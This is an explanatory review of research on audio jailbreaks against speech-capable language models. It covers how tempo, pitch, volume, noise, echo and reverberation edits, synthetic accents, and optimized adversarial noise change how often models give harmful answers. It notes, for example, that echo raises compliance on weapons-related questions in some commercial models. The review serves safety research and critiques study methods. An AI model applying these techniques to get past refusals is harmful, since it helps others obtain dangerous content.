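# Accent, Tone, Speed, Pitch and Background Noise as Audio Jailbreaks

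## How do speech models hear a request, and what can change without changing the words?

An audio language model takes sound as input and answers in text or speech. Such models run voice assistants, transcribe meetings and answer questions about recordings. Developers train them to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help breaking into someone's bank account. An audio jailbreak is a spoken input that gets a harmful answer anyway.

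The simplest audio jailbreaks change how a request sounds without changing its words. An attacker takes a request that the model refuses in a plain voice, then speeds up the recording, raises its pitch, adds crowd noise or has the request spoken in a different accent. A human listener would usually recognise the same request, but some models answer the altered version. Part of the reason is that the model receives these features of the sound along with the words.

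### From sound wave to answer

A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second. The resulting list of numbers is the waveform, and x(t) is its value at time t. Audio language models commonly use 16,000 measurements per second, so a four-second request is 64,000 numbers.

The first step turns the waveform into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), on a recent model from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives typical settings. A 25-millisecond window moves along the recording in 10-millisecond steps, and at each step the software records the energy in 128 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces them closely at low frequencies and widely at high ones, roughly matching human hearing. Our four-second request becomes a grid of about 400 columns and 128 rows.

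The grid then goes to the speech encoder, a neural network that condenses it into a sequence of vectors, each a list of numbers describing a short stretch of sound. Many developers take this part from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, which learned from 680,000 hours of speech according to *Whisper-AuT* (2026). The model in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) starts from one of the largest Whisper versions. All five models that Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) tested with jailbreaks in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* also borrow in some way from a version of Whisper. The Qwen team instead trained its encoder from scratch, on 20 million hours of audio for the model in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) and on 40 million for its successor. The training task was still much like Whisper's, with speech recognition making up 90% of the data for the Qwen3-Omni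 encoder.

An encoder that learned by transcribing speech keeps a good deal more than the words. *Whisper-AuT* cites earlier work by Gong and colleagues, who found information about non-speech sounds in the intermediate layers of Whisper's encoder. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) says that the speech waveform itself has "no separation between linguistic information and other acoustic aspects".

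The last part before the answer is an ordinary text language model, which expects vectors that stand for pieces of words. An adapter, usually a small network, converts the encoder's vectors into that format. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) describes the usual arrangement: the adapter's output acts like a run of language-model tokens, and the system joins it to whatever text the prompt contains. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, slightly simplified, the whole chain is

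next token = LM( adapter( encoder( x ) ), text so far )

and the model repeats this step until the answer is complete.

Mistral AI's *Voxtral* (2025) describes a model whose Whisper encoder produces 50 vectors per second of audio and whose adapter reduces these to 12.5 per second. The four-second request therefore reaches the language model as 50 vectors (plus padding, because Voxtral fills every recording up to a multiple of 30 seconds). At 1.5 times the speed, the same words last 2.7 seconds and arrive as 33 vectors, so the language model receives a different input.

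An end-to-end model works on features of the sound itself. A cascaded system first transcribes the speech and then passes only the text to a language model, so an edit to the audio can affect the response only if it changes the transcript.

### Refusals, and how researchers count failures

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers show the model such requests paired with refusals, or let it write several answers and reward the better ones. Even for an audio model, part of this training may use text. In the preference training described in *Voxtral*, which aimed to improve answers in general rather than safety in particular, the model wrote two answers to a conversation. A text-based reward model then ranked them using a transcript in place of the audio, so the ranking could not take the speaker's voice into account. Roh and colleagues suspect that a lack of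 safety training on audio is one reason spoken requests get past safeguards built for text.

A jailbreak is an input that gets around this training. Most of the attacks described below assume black-box access, which anyone with an account has. This means the attacker can send sound to the model and read its reply but doesn't know its parameters, the numbers it learned during training.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. With tens of thousands of answers to check, another model, called the judge, normally decides which ones count. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sends each recording to the model once and counts a success when Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labels the answer harmful and the answer is longer than 50 words. Qwen2-Audio gave 35 such answers to 262 unedited recordings, an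 attack success rate of about 13%.

Cheng and colleagues had three volunteers read seven models' answers to those 262 recordings. For every model, each volunteer counted more successes than the judge, Llama Guard 3, by between 1 and 12 answers. The difference is minor for a model that complies often, but a low attack success rate may be off by half. For VITA-1.5, the judge found 9 successes and the volunteers found 14, 17 and 19. Roh and colleagues checked the same judge on 50 hand-labelled answers in each of five languages, and its rate of missed harmful answers ranged from zero in Spanish and French to 8% in Portuguese.

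Other studies define success differently. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o as the judge, then read every flagged answer themselves, and counted partial but relevant information as a success. Their attack, Best-of-N, sends up to N randomly altered versions of one request and succeeds if the model answers any of them. A success rate after 7,200 tries is therefore not directly comparable to a rate after one try. *AEGIS* (2026) still uses Llama Guard 3 and reports the share of answers that it classifies as unsafe.

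A model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero, so some recent work also reports the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), MOSS-Audio-4B-Instruct is among the models that better resist attacks, but it also refuses many harmless requests.

### Signal edits

A signal edit is a standard processing step applied to a finished recording. Its formula converts the original waveform x(t) into a new one, x'(t).

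**Tempo.** Changing the tempo by a factor β divides the length of the recording by β. Cheng and colleagues write this as

x'(t) = x(β·t)

with β set to 0.5 or 1.5. Taken alone, the formula describes a tape played at the wrong speed, which shifts the pitch too: at β = 1.5 a 200 Hz voice would rise to 300 Hz, about seven semitones. Their software, the tempo function of the audio tool SoX, keeps the pitch where it was, so their results concern pace alone.

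**Pitch.** Musicians divide the octave, a doubling of frequency, into twelve equal steps called semitones. Shifting a voice by p semitones while keeping its length gives

new frequency = old frequency × 2^(p/12)

Raising a 200 Hz voice by 4 semitones multiplies its frequency by 2^(4/12), or 1.26, and gives about 252 Hz. Cheng and colleagues, who call this edit "tone", shift the pitch by up to 8 semitones in either direction, which would put the same voice at 317 Hz or 126 Hz. Their "intonation" edit cuts the recording into equal segments and raises each one more than the last, by 0, 4, 8 and 12 semitones in the steepest version, so the sentence ends an octave above where it began.

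**Volume and emphasis.** Volume is multiplication by a constant:

x'(t) = k·x(t)

Multiplying a waveform by k multiplies its power by k², so doubling the waveform quadruples its power. On a logarithmic spectrogram, a uniform volume change adds the same amount to every cell and leaves the pattern intact. Emphasis applies the factor to only one stretch of the recording. Cheng and colleagues multiply roughly the first second by 2, 5 or 10, which creates a step in the pattern. Very large factors also distort the sound, because a 16-bit recording cannot hold values beyond about ±32,768 and anything past that limit is cut off.

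**Added noise.** The edit mixes in a second sound n(t), such as a crowd, a machine, music or hiss:

x'(t) = x(t) + γ·n(t)

The factor γ sets how loud the noise is. Researchers report the result as a signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the speech relative to the noise, in decibels:

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log10( speech power / noise power )

At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −30 dB the noise has a thousand times the power of the speech.

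Some published values seem to reverse the sign in this formula. Cheng and colleagues give −30 dB for all their noise, which by the formula should drown out the request completely. Yet white noise changed the attack success rate of BLSP, one of the models they tested, by only 0.2 percentage points from 47.5%. Such a small change would be odd if the model could no longer make out the request, so the noise was probably 30 dB quieter than the speech. Hughes and colleagues also reverse the sign in their appendix, where noise is "inaudible" at −10 dB and dominant at 30 dB.

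**Echo.** An echo adds one delayed, weaker copy of the recording:

x'(t) = x(t) + α·x(t − d)

Roh and colleagues give a delay d of about 0.2 seconds, about the length of a syllable, and a strength α of 0.3. But their printed code sets α to 0.5, and their table of echo settings lists 0.6 as the baseline. The difference matters because an echo at 0.3 carries 9% of the original's power, while one at 0.6 carries 36%.

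**Reverberation.** A real room returns thousands of overlapping reflections. Engineers capture them in an impulse response h, the sound that a space gives back after a single sharp click, and apply it to a recording by convolution:

x'(t) = sum over all delays s of h(s)·x(t − s)

Every instant of speech sets off its own copy of the room's impulse response, and the copies add up. An impulse response with only two entries, 1 at no delay and 0.3 at 0.2 seconds, reproduces the simple echo exactly. Roh and colleagues used three responses: an ordinary room in which sound takes about 0.6 seconds to die away, a railway setting, and the resonance of a Teisco electric guitar. "Reverberation" in this literature can therefore mean sounds that no speaker's surroundings would produce.

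**Simulated whisper.** Roh and colleagues build this one in three steps. They turn the recording down to 0.3 of its level, remove high frequencies with a low-pass filter, and add faint white noise for breath:

x'(t) = lowpass( 0.3·x(t) ) + 0.005·n(t)

Their code removes frequencies above 1,500 Hz, then restores the result to full volume. This last step undoes the initial volume reduction but leaves the breath noise relatively louder. The result differs from a whisper because whispering stops the vocal folds from vibrating, so the voice loses its pitch, whereas this filter leaves a 200 Hz voice almost unchanged. "Muffled speech with a little hiss" would be a more accurate label, and any finding about whispering that relies on this edit is about muffling instead.

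Edits can also be combined, and their order matters. Hughes and colleagues point out that a pitch shift applied after background music is added shifts the music along with the voice.

### Delivery changes

A delivery change is a different way of speaking the same words, such as another accent, an angry or frightened tone, stress on a different word, or a real whisper. These differences are paralinguistic, meaning that they concern how something is said. No formula turns the plain recording into the new one, so somebody has to speak the sentence again or a speech synthesizer has to generate it, and many things change at once. A Kenyan and an Australian reading of one sentence differ in their vowels, rhythm and melody as well as in the speaker's voice. If a model refuses one and answers the other, it is hard to tell which difference caused this. With a signal edit, the experimenter at least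 knows what changed. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* also reports acoustic and signal attacks as separate classes.

Most of the accents in this research come from software. Roh and colleagues call an accent "natural" if it comes from a synthetic voice trained on the English of a country such as Singapore, Kenya or Nigeria, and "synthetic" if a voice built for another language, such as Korean or Arabic, reads English text. Neither involves a human speaker. Cheng and colleagues make their "celebrity accents" with voice conversion, which copies a famous person's timbre and manner of speaking, and use a speech generator to add laughter or screams to their emotional versions. Hughes and colleagues instead started from human recordings of their 159 requests.

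Synthetic voices are not a reliable substitute for human speech. *Voxtral* reports that when Mistral AI trained its model on synthesized questions alone, the model handled real human speech poorly, especially accented speech, and often transcribed questions instead of answering them. An experiment on synthetic accents could miss effects that real speakers would produce, or find effects that come from the synthesizer.

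### Noise fitted to one model

Adding crowd noise to a request is easy to confuse with a different attack, in which the noise is the product of an optimization against one particular model. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, give a clear example. They had full access to the parameters of Qwen2-Audio, so they could calculate how a tiny change to each number in the waveform would affect the probability of an output they had chosen in advance. They adjusted the waveform in the helpful direction, capped its loudness, and repeated this 5,000 times. In symbols, they searched for the sound x that maximizes

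p( chosen output | x ), with every |x(t)| ≤ ε

The sound contained no spoken request. Even with ε at 1% of full scale, it made the model produce the chosen text, such as a command to delete calendar events, in all ten trials.

A second experiment had the model transcribe ordinary speech overlaid with either random noise or noise fitted to the model. At the louder of two settings, the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken) was 0.21 with random noise and 0.55 with fitted noise. Since the two kinds of noise were about equally loud, the extra errors come from the fit to the model. The fit can also be fragile. After the researchers played their wake-word noise through a laptop speaker and recorded it on a phone, it stopped working when they raised or lowered the recording's sampling rate by a fifth.

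An attacker can add crowd noise or an echo, or speed up the tempo, without access to the model's parameters. These edits aren't tuned to a particular model, and the same edited file can be sent to any model that accepts sound.

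## Does a single change to speed, pitch, volume or noise make a model comply?

A single edit rarely makes a model comply. In most models it raises or lowers the attack success rate by a few percentage points. There are two big exceptions. SALMONN, an older family of open models, gives harmful answers far more often after many of these edits, and one study of commercial models reports very large effects on a few specialist topics.

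### Twenty edits on nine models

Cheng and colleagues ran the broadest test of single edits. They took 4,700 harmful questions from four public sets that researchers use on text and image models. They list 250 questions from AdvBench, one of the four sets, but the total is 4,700 only if all 520 AdvBench questions are counted. GPT-4o and human reviewers classified 2,497 of the questions as explicit threats and 2,203 as implicit.

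Google's text-to-speech software read each question aloud, and the team made 20 altered versions of every recording. Fifteen alter the signal by changing the tempo or pitch, making the first second louder, or adding background noise. The other five change the delivery, using three celebrity voices, laughter and screams. Nine models received each recording at their default settings, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, with the 50-word minimum already mentioned. GPT-4o-Audio got only 262 explicit and 237 implicit questions because the full set would have cost too much.

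The table covers the explicit questions. The columns after the unedited rate show how many percentage points each edit added or removed. "Loud start" makes the first second ten times louder, and "rising pitch" is the steepest version of that edit. The pitch changes in the two pitch columns are measured in semitones.

| Model | Unedited | Loud start | Speed ×0.5 | Speed ×1.5 | Rising pitch | Pitch −8 | Pitch +8 | Crowd noise | Machine noise | White noise |
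|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 47.5% | +0.6 | +2.8 | −2.6 | −13.6 | −3.1 | −2.4 | +0.8 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1% | −5.0 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −11.8 | −3.9 | −13.6 | −6.5 | −5.5 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | −4.0 | −4.4 | +1.1 | −3.3 | −5.1 | −3.2 | −7.7 | −6.1 | −4.6 |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4% | +21.4 | +13.3 | +14.3 | −25.0 | +2.8 | +8.8 | +16.1 | +20.3 | +7.0 |
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3% | +19.9 | +16.8 | −22.9 | +11.7 | +11.5 | +24.1 | +27.6 | +28.6 | +22.3 |
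| VITA-1.5 | 3.7% | 0.0 | +2.2 | −0.5 | +3.7 | +3.0 | +4.4 | +4.4 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| R1-AQA | 12.6% | +2.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +4.7 | +0.5 | +1.5 | −1.6 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2% | +1.0 | +1.6 | −2.2 | +3.8 | −0.2 | +7.9 | +1.9 | −1.1 | −4.3 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7% | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0.0 | +1.2 | +0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Small differences in this table may be due to chance. A model's answers vary between runs, so even with 2,497 questions, two runs on identical recordings could differ by up to about 2 points for Qwen2-Audio and 2.5 for SALMONN. Cheng and colleagues colour every change of 1 point or more in their version of the table, and some of those changes are probably due to chance.

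The changes in the two SALMONN models, which date from 2023, are far too big for that. SALMONN-7B gave harmful answers to 31.4% of the plain recordings and to about 53% when the first second was made ten times louder. Making it five times louder raised the rate just as much, and making it twice as loud produced two-thirds of the increase. In SALMONN-13B, adding machine noise nearly doubled the rate, from 31.3% to 59.9%.

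SALMONN may have refused few harmful requests even before the edits. *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compared the opening words of SALMONN-7B's harmful and harmless answers and found them mostly the same. The model tried to answer nearly everything, and many of its answers were labeled harmless because they were off topic. The paper also points out that Vicuna, the text model inside SALMONN, is not safety-aligned. An edit could therefore raise SALMONN's attack success rate without overcoming any refusals, by making its answers more relevant or pushing more of them past 50 words. The rate can't distinguish these effects from a drop in refusals.

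Outside SALMONN, the largest rise from a signal edit is 7.9 points, in MiniCPM-o-2.6 with the voice eight semitones higher. The mildest rising-pitch edit added only 5.6 points to VITA-1.5's rate, but that more than doubled it, from 3.7% to 9.3%. Qwen2-Audio's rate fell after 19 of the 20 alterations. SpeechGPT's rate fell to 0.5% when the voice went up eight semitones, though this may be because the model couldn't understand the questions.

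R1-AQA is a version of Qwen2-Audio trained further on questions about audio. Its rate rose after 16 of the 20 edits, mostly by 2 points or less. The two models also started from different rates (12.6% against 16.8%), so this is weak evidence that further training can change how a model responds to an edit.

The five delivery changes split the models in much the same way, adding 12 to 23 points in SALMONN-13B and subtracting about 4 to 5 in Qwen2-Audio. Most effects were smaller on the implicit questions. Machine noise again produced the largest rise, 9.2 points in SALMONN-13B, and no model outside the SALMONN pair gained more than 2.7 points.

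### The same edit can raise one model and lower another

Faster speech seems to give the most striking contrast in the table. Playing the request at 1.5 times normal speed added 14.3 points in SALMONN-7B but removed 22.9 in SALMONN-13B, a larger version of the same model.

The first of those numbers looks doubtful, and its plus sign may be a misprint for a minus. The same edit lowered SALMONN-7B's result on the implicit questions by 4.2 points, and every other large change in that model has the same sign on both question sets.

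The rising-pitch edit is a safer example of related models responding in opposite directions. Its steepest version lowered attack success by 25.0 points on SALMONN-7B and raised it by 11.7 on SALMONN-13B. Results on the implicit questions moved in the same directions (−11.3 and +2.0). Unrelated models also differed. Raising the voice by eight semitones increased attack success by 24.1 points on SALMONN-13B but reduced it by 13.6 on SpeechGPT. Machine noise increased it on both SALMONN models and reduced it on Qwen2-Audio.

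A single edit may have no effect on GPT-4o-Audio, the only commercial model in the table. It gave harmful answers to 2 of the 262 plain explicit recordings and to 6 after the most effective edits. Machine noise had its largest effect on the implicit questions, a rise of 1.7 points, which is again two answers becoming six. If an edit had no effect, eight harmful answers would still split six to two, or more unevenly, about 29% of the time. Cheng and colleagues made 40 such comparisons (20 alterations on two question sets), so a few splits like this should turn up by chance. Using a person as the judge instead of Llama Guard 3 can also change the count as much as the best edit did. Llama Guard 3 counted 2 harmful answers among the plain explicit recordings, while the three volunteers counted 3, 5 and 6.

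### Varying one property at a time

Hughes and colleagues developed their Best-of-N attack while testing audio models that had held up well against single edits. In those earlier tests, reported in their appendix, they used one synthetic American voice for the 159 requests and varied one property of the recording at a time over a wide range. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DiVA, an open model that combines Whisper's encoder with Llama 3 8B. They turned off Google's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same.

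| Edit | Range | Effect on plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.25 to 4 times normal | Near-zero success above 3 times; Gemini 1.5 Flash and DiVA comply most between 1 and 2 times; slower speech helps with Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Pitch | 10 semitones down to 10 up | No pattern, with some isolated spikes, mostly in DiVA |
| Volume | 0.01 to 100 times the original | No clear trend |
| Background speech | −25 to 25 dB | Rarely helps |
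| Background noise or music | −25 to 25 dB | Most success above 0 dB, where the request is still the louder sound |
| Reverberation | Small to large rooms | Minimal |

(The decibels here have their usual sign.)

Across all three models and all settings, the most effective single edit raised the attack success rate by about 5 percentage points, or 8 of the 159 requests. Part of that gain is probably luck, because it is the largest of many results. If a model had a 3% chance of complying with each request at every setting, it would comply with about 5 of 159 on average, but the best of twenty settings would typically show about 9.

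Hughes and colleagues suggest that the models resist single edits because their training already covers ordinary variation in sound. For volume, another, simpler reason is that a uniform change leaves the spectrogram's pattern intact. In a separate listening test, Gemini and GPT-4o often judged clips that differed only in volume or reverberation to be identical. By contrast, the loud first second used by Cheng and colleagues alters the pattern.

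*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested most of Cheng and colleagues' edits, apparently all but the laughter and screams, on a different set of 12 models. Each model received 18 versions of each of 246 harmful requests. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success. GPT-4o-Audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DiVA resisted these edits well, although random combinations of edits often succeeded.

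### Fast speech and Qwen2-Audio

One result conflicts sharply with these small effects. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) tested Qwen2-Audio on 95 harmful requests, keeping the wording fixed and trying each version once. Four requests succeeded in a neutral voice at 150 words a minute, and 32 succeeded in a fast voice at 235, about 1.6 times the speed. Cheng and colleagues sped up recordings for the same model by almost as much, but the success rate rose by only 1.1 points.

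The two experiments sped up the speech in different ways. Cheng and colleagues compressed a finished recording, while Qian and Li had Microsoft's speech synthesizer say the sentence again at a faster pace, which makes theirs a delivery change. A synthesizer may alter rhythm and emphasis along with speed, and Qian and Li say their test doesn't isolate a single acoustic cause.

Their other voices suggest that speed wasn't the main cause. A whispering voice, at 120 words a minute, was slower than the neutral one, and 28 of the 95 requests succeeded. A low, commanding voice from a different speaker spoke at 140 words a minute, and 29 succeeded. If slow and fast versions both raise compliance about sevenfold, something else they share must be causing much of the increase.

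Even without signal edits, Qwen2-Audio's compliance rate varies between studies. It answered 4.2% of plain requests in Qian and Li's test and 16.8% of explicit requests in Cheng and colleagues'. Yang and colleagues got harmful answers in 28.1% of attempts, but they used different questions and added a typed instruction asking for detailed steps. The differences between these rates are larger than the effect of any signal edit on the model in Cheng and colleagues' table, so only comparisons within one study are reliable.

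Cheng and colleagues' test of whether speeding up a recording jailbreaks Qwen2-Audio is more direct than Qian and Li's and about 26 times larger. Qian and Li have also kept their recordings and code private to limit misuse, so their result is harder for others to check.

### Noise beside a typed question

Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment on distracting noise. They gave each model a harmful question as text, with an audio file containing 2 to 14 seconds of silence or random noise. The audio contained no speech, so the experiment doesn't test noisy speech. They tried 350 questions on Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and the two SALMONN models. They asked each question five times and counted a success if any of the five answers was harmful.

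With no audio file, Qwen-Audio gave at least one harmful answer to 19.7% of the questions. Adding a meaningless audio file changed this rate by up to 32.6 percentage points. That must be an increase, to about 52%, because the rate started below 32.6%. Random noise affected all four models. Silence affected both Qwen models but made little difference to SALMONN.

Mishearing can't explain these results, since the question was written. Adding an audio input, even an empty one, changed how often the Qwen models complied. Yang and colleagues found that the added sound also changed the models' internal representations of the question, which may help explain why refusal training fails to carry over. But the experiment provides little evidence about requests spoken in a noisy room. In Cheng and colleagues' test, where the question was in the audio, all three kinds of background noise lowered Qwen2-Audio's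 compliance rate, by between 4.6 and 7.7 points.

The noise experiment did not include Gemini 1.5 Pro. Yang and colleagues' 70.7% success rate against that model came from a different attack in the same paper, which changed the wording of the request by spelling a harmful word aloud letter by letter and adding a long typed prompt.

### Very large effects on specialist topics

*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a single edit can make a commercial model comply. The researchers, from the security company Enkrypt AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an October 2024 preview of GPT-4o-Audio. They used a small speech synthesizer to read the requests, then added an echo or changed the pitch, speed or volume. GPT-4.1 judged the responses.

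The results depend heavily on the topic. For general harmful requests, such as planning a crime, most edits succeeded less than 10% of the time. For questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, adding an echo succeeded 75% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74% with GPT-4o-Audio. Pitch and volume changes did about as well. For questions about child sexual exploitation, the judge marked Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers as inappropriate for 63% of the sped-up requests and 57% of the louder ones. The other two models stayed below 25%.

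Unedited recordings of the weapons-related questions already succeeded 25% of the time with GPT-4o-Audio and 19% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions themselves may be part of the reason, because the software that generated them can wrap a request in a fictional scenario, a role-play or a coding task, which are themselves text jailbreaks.

A rise from 25% to 74% on about 100 questions is far larger than chance would produce. The exploitation set has only about 30 questions per edit, so 63% is 19 answers, but the rise from near zero is still too large to be chance.

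Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models match acoustic patterns and don't rely on the meaning of a request. If that fully explained the results, an echo should also unlock general harmful requests, but it mostly didn't. An edit may instead make a model comply when it was already close to doing so. That would fit GPT-4o-Audio's results on weapons-related questions, but it wouldn't explain why attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro involving child exploitation went from almost never succeeding to succeeding 63% of the time.

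The volume result is the hardest to believe, because Hughes and colleagues changed the volume by factors of up to 100 and saw no clear trend in Gemini 1.5. A newer Gemini could be more sensitive, or the louder recordings could have been distorted. Another group should repeat this test before anyone relies on it.

Kumar and colleagues also contrast GPT-4o's 0% success rate on typed questions with the 74% for audio. The typed questions went to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the audio to the October preview, so the comparison changes the model version as well as the input format. The echo result doesn't have this problem, because the plain and echoed recordings went to the same model.

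### Does any edit work across models?

None of Cheng and colleagues' 20 alterations raised the attack success rate in all nine models on explicit questions. Half speed came closest, with a rise in seven, but most of that effect comes from SALMONN, and the average change across the other seven models is 0.4 points. Machine noise produced the largest rise in the table, yet it lowered the average of those seven by 2 points. Without SALMONN, the signal edits produced 53 rises, 48 falls and 4 unchanged results, which is close to the even split expected by chance.

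The Gemini tests don't show that half speed works consistently either. Slower speech gave Gemini 1.5 Pro one of its larger increases in compliance, while Gemini 1.5 Flash complied most at normal to double speed. The evidence for an echo is stronger, because it worked on two models from different companies in Kumar and colleagues' test. But that result was for one topic, and the room reverberation that Hughes and colleagues tried had almost no effect.

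Two other benchmarks use similar edits but can't show whether a single change is enough, because both search for a version that works. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Jailbreak*, also start from 1,495 text jailbreaks that had already got past ChatGPT's safeguards. They then search for the mix and strength of edits that draws the fewest refusals. One of the seven edits may add a tone above 20,000 Hz, but most of these models should never receive it, because they take audio with 16,000 measurements per second, which can't carry frequencies above 8,000 Hz. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* covers newer models and uses milder edits, with pitch changes of about three semitones at most, but it also tries several versions of each request.

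The newest commercial models with published results for individual edits are Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, from 2025. An attacker with only one try would be close to guessing which edit to use, unless someone had already tested that model on that kind of request. More tries improve the odds. When Cheng and colleagues sent GPT-4o-Audio 32 combinations of edits per question, the attack success rate rose from 0.7% to 8.4%.

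## Does accented speech get past refusals, and what do echo, reverberation and whispering add?

An ordinary accent makes little difference to whether a model refuses. In the main experiment on accented English, voices with Kenyan, Nigerian and Singaporean accents got harmful answers almost as rarely as US voices. The rate of harmful answers rose sharply when a voice built for another language read the English text, and again when the experimenters added reverberation. Reverberation also made many words hard to recognise, and the foreign-language voices may have done the same, so it isn't clear that accents caused the increase.

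### The voices and the models

Roh and colleagues made their accented recordings from 400 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. They used TTSMaker, an online speech synthesizer, to turn the requests into speech. The six natural accents came from Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the Philippines, Kenya and Nigeria, with one voice each. For the synthetic accents, they gave English text to voices built for Chinese, Korean, Japanese, Arabic, Portuguese, Spanish and Tamil, with two voices per language.

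They tested five open models from 2024 and early 2025: Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, MiniCPM-o-2.6, Ultravox and Singapore's MERaLiON. They chose models that refuse well. On VoiceBench, a public leaderboard for voice assistants, each had complied with only 1.7% to 5.2% of spoken AdvBench requests. If one of these models starts giving harmful answers, it has probably stopped refusing, whereas SALMONN tried to answer nearly everything even before any edit.

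An attack counted as a success if Llama Guard 3 labelled the answer unsafe. The team checked Llama Guard 3 only on answers to echoed requests in languages other than English, so its accuracy on accented English is unknown.

### Natural and synthetic accents

With natural accents, the models gave harmful answers 2.5% of the time on average, ranging from 2.1% for the Nigerian voice to 3.2% for the Singaporean one. The rate for US voices reading all 520 requests was 2.0%. The Kenyan voice got 47 harmful answers in 2,000 attempts, about 7 more than it would have got at the US rate. MERaLiON complied slightly less often with the natural accents (4.0%) than with the US voices (4.9%).

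Synthetic accents did much better, with a reported average of 11.4%. Results by accent ranged from 2.8% for the Chinese voices to 19.3% for the Japanese ones. The highest result for a single model was 33.2%, for the Japanese voices on Qwen2-Audio.

The seven synthetic accents in the paper's table average 12.8%. The dataset description mentions eight, so the lower figure may include one that the table omits. To account for the difference, the missing accent would need a success rate of about 1.7%, close to that of the US voices.

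*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* says this experiment shows that synthetic non-native accents succeed more often than native ones. The experiment included no non-native speakers, so it can't support a conclusion about them. It also can't separate the effect of an accent from the effect of how the team produced it, since no accent appears in both groups. A Korean who speaks English has learned to make English sounds, at least roughly, but a synthesizer built for Korean may have to piece English words together from Korean sounds, and the result could be stranger than anything a person would say.

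The Chinese voices fit this explanation. They got about as few harmful answers as the natural accents, which suggests that a non-native accent alone isn't enough to weaken refusals. Perhaps their developer had also trained them on English. A word error rate for each synthetic voice would help settle this, but Roh and colleagues don't report any.

Synthetic speech can sometimes stand in for real speech. For *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to cues in a voice or its surroundings, three adults re-recorded scripts that a synthesizer had read. Results for the human and synthetic recordings differed by at most 3.2 percentage points. The re-recorded cues included emotion, gender and background sound but not accent, so the doubt about the Japanese and Arabic voices remains.

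### Reverberation

Roh and colleagues then applied their five edits to every voice. The table gives the average attack success rate across the five models, recalculated from the individual results because some of the paper's averages don't match them. The last two columns give Whisper-large-v3's word error rate on the edited recordings.

| Edit | US voices | Natural accents | Synthetic accents | Word error rate, US | Word error rate, natural |
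|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.5% | 12.8% | not given | not given |
| Whisper effect | 2.2% | 3.6% | 15.5% | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Echo | 2.5% | 10.1% | 20.9% | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Guitar reverberation | 17.6% | 35.0% | 36.3% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Room reverberation | 27.7% | 32.2% | 26.7% | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Railway reverberation | 28.4% | 28.8% | 26.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |

In the paper's tests on MERaLiON, room reverberation raised the Kenyan voice's jailbreak success rate from 4% to 61.25%. The same edit raised the US voices' rate from 4.9% to 44.0%, so most of the rise does not depend on the Kenyan accent. The other five natural accents reached 52% to 59% with reverberation.

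Across all five models, railway reverberation brought the US voices and the natural accents to nearly the same success rate. Room reverberation raised the rate for the US voices by 26 points, which left them only 4.5 points below the natural accents. The synthetic accents had a much higher success rate than the others before reverberation but a slightly lower one afterwards. On Ultravox, room reverberation reduced the success rate for five of the seven synthetic accents, and the rate for the Arabic voices fell from 19.1% to 7.3%.

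Guitar reverberation was the strongest edit on average for accented speech. Accent does seem to matter with this edit, since jailbreaks succeeded twice as often with natural accents as with the US voices. An attacker could apply the edit to an audio file, but the result has little bearing on everyday use.

In Roh and colleagues' test, room reverberation took DiVA from 1.0% to 24.8% with the US voices, whereas Hughes and colleagues found that reverberation had minimal effect on DiVA and two Gemini models. The two groups used different requests and different judges, but the reverberation itself probably explains more of the gap. An ordinary room probably wouldn't make a good recogniser get more than a third of the words wrong in clean synthetic speech, so Roh and colleagues' "room" edit may have been much harsher than its name suggests.

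### Echo

Echo gives the study's best evidence for an effect of accent, adding only half a point for the US voices but 7.6 points for the natural accents. The increase ranged from 3.8 points for the Filipino voice to 11.6 for the South African one. MiniCPM-o-2.6 was the most affected model, rising from about 2% to nearly 18%, while DiVA rose only from 1.6% to 3.1%.

Poor intelligibility doesn't explain this difference well. Without the Kenyan voice, the echoed natural accents had a word error rate of 0.11, compared with 0.09 for the US voices. Whisper transcribed both groups about equally well, yet the models complied several times as often with one of them.

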